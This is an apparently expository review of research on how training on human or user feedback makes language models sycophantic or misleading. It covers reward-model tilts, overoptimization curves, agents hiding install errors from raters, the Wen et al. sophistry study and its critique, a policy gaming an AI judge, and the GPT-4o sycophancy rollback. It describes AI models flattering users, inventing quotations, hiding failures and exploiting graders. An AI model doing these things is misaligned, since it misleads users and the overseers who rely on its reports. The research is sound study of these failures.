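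Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it feels more supportive of the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shared belief should matter most when the person who writes the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent raters do, but they haven't tested this. The annotators for InstructGPT mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, whereas someone who clicks a thumbs-up button in a chatbot is judging an answer to their own. On the driver's question, a user who has already concluded that the answer is 45 mph is unlikely to notice that it is wrong. Independent raters would help less with a mistake this natural, because many of them would make it too.

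### How often the reward tilts towards agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took questions from trivia, common-misconception and algebra benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In one type of prompt, the user suggests an answer, for instance by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it does. In another, the user replies to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, language models wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the responses. These had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

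On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer, and similar for all three reward models despite their different sizes. On most prompts, however, the corrective responses scored higher on average, so optimizing for the reward should make a policy less sycophantic there. An average over all prompts would hide both effects.

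The team then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They applied best-of-N sampling to a language model that hadn't written any of the test responses. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less often on the others, as the theory predicted. The team also compared that model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and found that the trained version was more sycophantic. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because they took both versions ready-made and didn't control the training.

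The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the best-of-N result. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the team didn't control for length or sentiment. Since reward models are known to score hedged answers lower, some of the gap may reflect a preference for style. The prompts also include "What is your favorite color? I think the answer is Blue", which contains no factual error to correct. The three reward models are small compared with those in deployed systems, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge.

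### Penalising agreement

The theory also yields a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. When every agreeing answer scores 1 higher than every correction, λ is 1 at any β, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 30%. In the example with a few very persuasive answers, λ is 0 at β = 0.5 and 0.86 at β = 2. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this correction gives the one closest in KL to the result of ordinary RLHF. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone, so a clear correction still gains on a muddled one. It also leaves the starting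 model's sycophancy where it was. Because calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts.

They haven't trained a model with this penalty, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The main difficulty is detecting agreement. A developer could use an LLM judge, a small classifier or a signal from the model's internal activations, but agreement is often implicit or takes the form of selective framing. A policy that loses reward for detected agreement will tend to learn the kinds the detector misses.

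*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward built from explicit criteria, including sycophancy. To test for sycophancy, models were asked to rate a piece of text after the user claimed to like or dislike it. A larger sycophancy penalty made the ratings depend much less on the user's opinion, even for types of text excluded from training. Some dependence remained, partly because the grading was imprecise. When the grader gives the more sycophantic of two responses the lower sycophancy score, increasing the penalty gives that response a greater advantage.

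The penalty also requires someone to know that the user's belief is false. That is easy for the driver's question, but then a verifiable reward could score the answer directly. When nobody knows the answer, a developer can't tell when to apply the penalty, and applying it everywhere would punish agreement with users who are right. Fein and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to remove this bias from reward models. The most plausible use is to train on questions with known answers and hope that the habit of correcting people carries over to other questions.

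### When more optimization makes answers worse

The covariance result describes one behaviour at a time. Gao and colleagues measured overall quality in their experiment with a large reward model as the stand-in for human judges, and fitted formulas to the way its score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in the large model's score is

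best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both depend on the method and on the reward model used for training. In the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

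Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory implied them. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using data up to N = 1,000, also predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Random error in the reward model doesn't explain the fall in quality, at least in the simplest case. It makes some of the apparent improvement illusory, because selecting high scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of each apparent gain is real, so quality would keep rising with the score. Either the errors are distributed differently or the fall has another cause. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be that the relationship between score and quality weakens as the policy moves away from the answers that the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers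 might always be better in the training comparisons, and the reward model might learn to keep raising the score as length increases. Optimization would then produce answers longer than any in the comparisons, where extra length no longer helps.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimization. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they did barely better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

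Similar curves appear with other kinds of training. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit the recorded comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A correction for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric. In its medical test, the score used to represent true quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score from the training rubric kept rising, to 72%. In science, the quality score fell 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps.

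Gao and colleagues measured quality with a stand-in for human judges, so their curve shows what happens when the training reward departs from the human reward, but not what happens when the human reward departs from the truth. They call this the main limitation of their work and give the example of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If raters prefer a wrong argument, their approval can keep rising while accuracy falls, and a curve of human approval would not show the fall.

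For the same reason, collecting more comparisons fixes only some mistakes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of dividing the optimization into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each round. If a and b stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances add up to d, the final score improves by b × d × log k. The new comparisons help by correcting the reward model's errors about answers it hadn't seen before, but they don't correct a mistake that the raters repeat in every round.

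*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has the same limitation. Its formula justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL for ten times as many comparisons. But its theory assumes that every comparison either follows the true reward exactly or departs from it by random noise, and biased raters would do worse. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) comes closer to how real people rate. It uses repeated human ratings to forecast how much human ratings will rise after light optimization against a given score. A developer could use this forecast to spot a bad reward model, but the method still treats the ratings as the goal.

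### Raters who see only part of what happened

A careful, competent rater can also reward the wrong thing when part of the model's work is hidden. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer, for example, usually hasn't seen the web pages that the model read to produce it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the rater uses what is visible to form a belief about what probably happened, and judges by the average value of the possibilities. Standard RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything, so the reward model learns to score the work by how good it looks to the rater.

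In one example, an AI agent is supposed to install software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. When the log shows neither success nor an error, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success is worth 6, a skipped installation 0, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair. If half of all attempts succeed, a normal attempt is worth 1 on average and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0.5. But a rater who sees no message may think there is only a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the installation was skipped. That rater values silence at −1 on average, and so values an attempt with hidden errors at 2.5. Training will favour hiding errors unless the rater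 is at least 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues prove that some failure of this kind is unavoidable under their assumptions. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

If one policy looks best but isn't, and another is truly best but doesn't look it, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, a term that refers to the rater's false belief and doesn't require the policy to intend it.

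They call the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make good work visible. In their example, the installer normally prints nothing when it succeeds, and a suspicious rater takes the silence to mean the agent skipped the step. So the policy learns to print a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. In a written argument, the equivalent might be padding a short, sound proof with routine checks to reassure the reader.

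The theorem assumes a single rater with fixed values, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and who judges correctly whatever is visible. It also assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that training has fully optimized the policy, and that identical events always look the same to the rater. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. They don't model raters who lack time or skill, though a rater who skips half of a proof is in a similar position to one who was never shown that half. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves would avoid the problem, because they would know how often there is a failure when none is visible.

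One possible remedy is to include a model of the rater's beliefs in the training method, so that it can infer what the rater values from how things looked to them. Even a perfect model of those beliefs may not be enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater would mind the hiding. Lang and colleagues tried the remedy in four small simulations where standard RLHF had produced the wrong behaviour. The remedy produced the right behaviour in three, one of which they attribute to luck.

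## Does training on human feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

In theory, training favours convincing wrong answers whenever the reward does. The theory doesn't establish how often real rewards do this, or whether an answer that fools a reward model also fools people. In the best-known test, Wen and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning and paid people to judge answers from before and after training. They were looking for what they call unintended sophistry, in which a policy gets better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although its developers wanted only correct answers. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive. Wen and colleagues tested whether standard training has the same effect and found that it does, but researchers who later reanalysed the study dispute how standard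 the training was.

### Two tasks and three rewards

One task used questions about long passages from the QuALITY collection. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or around 15 minutes of reading for most people. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer to each question. The team kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The other task used programming problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. The true reward in this experiment therefore measures whether the answer or program is correct, but not the quality of the argument.

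The policies were small models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. Wen and colleagues first trained both to imitate examples, then trained the question-answering policy in two separate runs with different reward models. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements, collected in an earlier study of debate, of answers and arguments about such passages. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and choose the better answer.

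For programming, training used the stand-in reward described earlier, which is given when a program passes the two simplest available tests. It was chosen to resemble people's own checks.

The evaluators, who judged the results, took no part in the training. For the questions, the team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. For the programs, the team used ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The team had started with 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who cheated, were careless or did very badly in practice rounds, including some who simply agreed with the model.

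The evaluators had a financial incentive to judge accurately. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For a verdict on a program, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on the verdict's accuracy and their confidence in it. They judged answers to 250 questions or problems in each setting, never saw the same one twice, and didn't know which policy had produced an answer. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

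### What the evaluators accepted

Training barely changed how often the policies were correct, but the evaluators approved more of the answers after training and made more mistakes in judging them.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
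| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from cases that both policies got wrong, about 100 in each setting, so that they compared the policies on the same questions. Both question-answering runs began from the same policy, so the 5.7-point difference between their starting rates (41.0% and 46.7%) roughly indicates how much the rate varies with the sample. The increases of about 24 percentage points are much larger than this difference.

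On the questions, the rise in approval understates how many more wrong answers evaluators accepted. If about half of the answers are wrong, accepting 24 percentage points more of them should raise approval by 12 points. Approval rose by only 6.0 and 9.4 points, which suggests that evaluators also accepted slightly fewer of the correct answers. This estimate is rough because the false positive rates come from only part of the sample. But it fits the overall error rates, which show that evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient, and that they did worse than chance with the task-specific reward.

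The error rate rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones don't explain the result. On the questions, it rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one. On the programs, it rose for 90%. If training had no effect, average increases this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time on the questions and 4.9% on the programs, where there were only ten evaluators. Evaluators also tried at least as hard when judging the trained policy. They used the full three minutes on questions from both policies, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

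Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes. On the questions, they marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%, so the confidence figures aren't reliable as probabilities.

### How the wrong answers convinced people

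Wen and colleagues compared wrong answers from before and after training, along with the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts. The untrained policy already invented evidence, but often badly. One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both policies gave the same wrong answer, that publishers would have more funds. The untrained policy offered a loose argument about subscriptions, while the trained policy presented what looked like quotations from the passage, which named researchers and put the benefit to the economy in the billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed with the trained policy, citing the "statement and statistics". The figures wouldn't have supported the answer even if they had come from the passage, because a benefit to the economy isn't income for publishers.

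The trained policy also selected quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one example, the question was whether the Belphins, the rulers in a story, are robots or aliens. They are robots. Both policies answered aliens and quoted the story. An evaluator noticed that the untrained policy's quotation didn't support its claim, but the trained policy's quotations convinced the evaluator who saw them. Checking that a quotation is real doesn't help in such a case, because the evidence against the answer is in a part of the story that the policy's argument omitted.

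The untrained policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which helped evaluators see that something was wrong. Training removed this clue by making the policy's arguments for wrong answers more consistent. It also made their errors about cause and effect subtler.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet evaluators caught its error more easily.

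That program was also harder to read, with nested loops and no helper functions (small named pieces that divide up the code). The wrong programs as a group tended to have fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on tests, which the policy had in effect been trained to pass.

The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk must give change to a queue of customers. The untrained policy's program read the notes paid by the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and an evaluator spotted this from one line of code. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake. It passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator accepted it.

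### Training on correctness instead

Reinforcement learning might make answers more convincing regardless of the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained more policies on the true reward, which gave credit only for a correct answer or for a program that passed every test. Evaluators judged a random 160 of the 250 cases. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the original rewards.

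On the questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing, so many evaluators chose "unsure". The training had rewarded only the answer, so nothing encouraged a good explanation. On the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence more closely matched the programs' actual correctness. The control suggests that the choice of reward, not reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers persuasive. It also shows a drawback of checking only final answers, since readers find it hard to trust a correct answer with a poor explanation.

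The team also tested whether a probe could detect the trained policy's wrong programs. A probe looks for a pattern in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A published probe had scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code after a secret trigger. On this scale, 50% is guessing and 100% means that the probe ranks every flawed program above every sound one. On the policy from this experiment, even the best of many versions of the probe did little better than guessing.

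Wen and colleagues conclude that detectors built for deliberately misleading models may not work on models that become misleading by accident. That warning is fair, but there may have been nothing for the probe to detect, because a policy trained to pass two simple tests could write a wrong program without any internal sign that the program is wrong. Probes can also do well on deliberately built examples by relying on superficial cues. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found that other deception probes often classified harmless texts as deceptive, including openly sarcastic answers and translations of a deceptive line.

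### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the experiment's code as a first step towards building on it. Using the questions and the general reward model, they saw the same pattern, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But a trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, which was A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model supplied with the code chose B for 88.5% of questions, which the original team hadn't known.

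This was probably because the policy was usually given too little of the story to determine the answer. The training code cut off each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but that is 8.5 times the limit in the code.

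The reward models received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but not the story. They couldn't check whether a quotation was genuine or whether the story supported the answer, so they could only learn to reward arguments that sounded right. The main text of the original paper doesn't mention this. An appendix leaves the story out of its list of the reward models' inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's, so readers couldn't tell that the policy received the story and the reward models didn't.

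Because the policy could rarely work out the correct answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could improve little except persuasion. The policy could still raise its reward by choosing either option and inventing good evidence for it. Its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, both close to guessing. The reward model received the argument but none of the evidence, which made it an extreme version of the partly informed rater that Lang and colleagues analyse.

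The control with the true reward doesn't show that the policy had enough information to answer most questions. Wen and colleagues took the improvement in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. But if the control used the same shortened stories, the policy could have become more accurate by improving on the minority of questions that the opening pages answer, or by learning from clues in the wording of the options.

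The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would also be harder to read. If so, the trained policy's code would be tangled partly because of the limit, and not only because of pressure to get past human readers.

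### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with both problems fixed. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could process longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer. In the original set-up, the policy chose first, so its argument could only defend that choice.

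Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, and the policy's answers became fairly balanced between A and B. A general reward model trained on people's preferences had improved the policy's reading comprehension on the same task where it had previously seemed to improve only persuasiveness.

The corrected run doesn't show which change was responsible. To find out, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy fell back to near chance, as expected, but it no longer declined as the reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but they don't by themselves produce the reward hacking. This contradicts the paper's statement at one point that the two flaws were entirely responsible for the hacking. The new model or the new prompts must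 also have mattered, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way.

Chandna and colleagues also call a result reward hacking only if accuracy falls. The broader definition used earlier also covers a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance.

The new prompts may also have helped the judge by describing a system that marks whether each quotation matches the story, and by telling the reward model not to trust quotations that don't. This makes invented quotations, one of the main tactics in the original experiment, much less useful. The precaution is sensible, but it goes beyond fixing a mistake in the code.

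Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings. Their computing budget was small, and each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They argue that a policy would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people, so the human study matters less once the reward hacking is gone.

That argument isn't fully convincing, because accuracy can rise while wrong answers also become more persuasive. Suppose the wrong answers in the corrected run became as convincing as in the original, so that the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, wrong answers that people accept would fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%. People would be misled slightly less often, but they would catch a much smaller share of the remaining errors. The results from the corrected run cover accuracy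 and reward, so they can't show whether this happened.

### A flaw or a design choice?

A version of the critique on the online forum LessWrong (2025) includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward models to imitate real raters who don't have time to check a long document. They didn't instruct the policy to deceive or design a reward for deceiving people, and they think misleading the human evaluator still counts as unintended because a flawed reward model is different enough from a human evaluator. They also point out that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They describe the experiment as a model organism, a system built with known flaws so that researchers can study their effects.

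The reply's case for the reward models is reasonable. A rater who has three minutes to judge an argument about a passage that takes 15 minutes to read will judge parts of the argument by how they sound. But the evaluators in this experiment had the passage, so they could still look up a quotation or search for a name. A reward model without the passage therefore has less information than the people it is meant to imitate. In the earlier debate study that the team cites as a precedent, judges had other help, such as a tool that confirmed quotations.

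The defence doesn't extend to the shortened stories, because limits on a rater's time are a reason to restrict what the reward model sees, not what the policy sees. In most uses of RLHF, the worry is that a policy that could give the correct answer will learn to give a convincing wrong one because it earns more reward. Here the policy mostly had no correct answer to give. Some companies will make the same mistake, and it is useful to know what happens when they do. But the original paper presented its set-up as a standard pipeline, and readers had no reason to think that the policy lacked the full stories.

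### What survives

The critique doesn't dispute the measurements of people. Evaluators with money at stake accepted many more wrong answers after the models were trained, and the change was in the same direction in almost all of the comparisons. Gupta and colleagues, who include one of the critique's authors, suggest defining deception by its effects, for example as output that systematically makes an evaluator less accurate. The trained models fit that description regardless of why they came to mislead evaluators or whether they intended to.

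The question-answering results therefore support the narrower conclusion that, when a policy lacks the facts and the reward can't check them, training can produce arguments that fool people who can check some of them. The policies never trained against these evaluators, so what they learned from a reward model carried over to people. The conditions are plausible, since people ask models questions that neither they nor the model can settle. But the results don't show how much more convincing wrong answers become under well-run RLHF, and the 24-point increase isn't a reliable estimate of that.

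The programming result is more reliable. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the reward did depend on whether the program worked, though only in simple cases. In the LessWrong version, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the problems they found explained most of the programming effect. But the original team chose a reward that resembled the evaluators' habits, and training on two simple tests naturally produced programs that pass simple tests. The result therefore shows what happens when training targets a known weakness in human checking, but not that a reward model fitted to human preferences would reward programs that exploit the same weakness.

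Neither side disputes that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in commercial systems that optimized for users' own ratings, which differ from the judgements of paid annotators. An experiment that combined the two sides' methods would settle more of the dispute. It would train a model with the full stories, then have people judge its wrong answers from before and after training.

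### Evidence from other training runs

Later work fills part of this gap with automatic judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker language model as the judge. They mainly studied a remedy, debate training, but the version without it is a useful comparison. Both models saw the whole problem, so missing information can't explain the outcome. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that were favourable.

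Training at first raised the policy's accuracy from slightly below the judge's own to a peak of about 73%, compared with 77% for a policy trained on the known answers. The policy's accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to whether the answer was correct.

Some of the tricks the policy learned would probably not work on people. For example, by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that imitated commentary from the judge or another participant. Other tricks were closer to what misled the human evaluators, including authoritative language, skipped steps and claims that the problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments also became less careful as training went on, although the researchers never updated the judge. The assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated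 the policy's steps.

When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited it to fewer than 50 words, roughly the position of a rater in a hurry, the policy exploited it sooner. Asking the judge which of two solutions was better also led to faster hacking, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Pairwise comparison is the usual format for collecting human preferences, so this is discouraging, although people may not respond to the format as this judge did.

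Ordinary training pipelines provide weaker evidence for the same effect. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two openly published models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through successive stages of training. At each stage, it measured how well an answer's justification helped three language models, acting as raters, tell whether the answer was correct. This measure changed little overall, but it fell between the stage where the models imitate examples and the next, where they are trained directly on recorded preferences. The fall was mostly in wrong answers. The researchers suggest that preference training makes all responses more fluent, which removes signs that would otherwise reveal errors. Something similar happened to the inconsistent arguments in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2 were not designed to show this effect.

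*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval rose while content got worse. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These measures of the model's language don't show how many people came to believe something false.

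Using language models as raters limits what such studies can establish. Gupta and colleagues argue that a claim about misleading people typically needs some validation with people. The mathematics experiment shows why, because the policy's most common way of misleading the judge depended on the judge being a machine.

One further study used people to supply training data, not to measure persuasion. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) trained models on examples and comparisons from small language models and from people working under a time limit. Preference training improved on imitating the examples only when the comparisons were reliable. When they were unreliable, the model overfitted to the raters' mistakes unless the researchers kept it very close to its starting point, and that constraint prevented it from correcting serious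 errors. The researchers got better results by using the comparisons to replace poor training examples with better answers from the model, then training the model to imitate the revised examples.

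## What changes when the users themselves supply the reward?

A developer can also collect judgements from its own customers, most simply through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. These ratings are free and plentiful, and the users know what they meant by their questions, which InstructGPT's annotators had to guess.

But users usually rate an answer before they find out whether it was right. Someone who accepts 45 mph in the driver's example and plans a 60-mile round trip will allow 80 minutes for it. The trip takes 90, but by then the thumbs-up is already in the data. Annotators may not know the truth either, but the developer can give them more time or a source to check. Users may also want to hear that their belief, plan or behaviour was right.

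Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that when users supply the reward, a policy can also learn to treat different users differently, because their messages reveal something about them. A policy generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

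### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (The persuasion experiments in the next section used a version from March 2025, before this update.)

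OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

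A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can be enough to make an agreeable wrong answer score higher than a correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores the agreeable answer 1 point below the correction, while users' ratings score it 2 points above. If the developer multiplies the ratings by 0.4 and adds them to the main signal, the correction scores 0.2 points higher. With a weight of 0.6, the agreeable answer scores 0.2 points higher.

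An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says that OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the later account to mean that the ratings had never before served as an additional reward, and called any use of them risky. Neither account reports an experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes, so the episode is only suggestive evidence of their effect.

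The tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage suggested that they liked it. But a model trained on thumbs ratings should do well on them whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the ones required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

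By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems such as deception or flaws in the model's personality, even when users responded well. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on users' ratings.

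### Votes on a leaderboard

Users' preferences can also influence developers through public rankings. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, and the site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn those votes into a score for each model. It also supplied comparisons for one of the reward models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the formula:

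P(A's answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄]))

The βs are the two models' scores. Each z measures how much more of a style feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. The four features are length, headers, bold text and lists. The length difference is divided by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens (0.33) than when it has 500 (0.02).

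Length had the largest effect, and formatting mattered much less. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B substantially. The adjusted ranking still doesn't measure correctness. Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with quality, for instance when an answer to a reasoning question includes its working, so the adjustment may also remove some real merit.

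Users' votes also vary with tone. For *Sentiment Control*, Arena had a language model label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to those in every other tone except mildly negative. A correct derivation in a neutral tone may therefore be at a disadvantage, although these results are also observational and the models that wrote more positively may have given better answers.

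In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

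AINews reports that the version Meta released publicly ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had labelled its Arena entry experimental and said it was optimized for conversation. This experimental version dropped in the rankings when Arena controlled for style and tone, which suggests that style and tone had won it many of its votes. These results don't show that it was less accurate than the public version.

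### Why people trust agreeable advice

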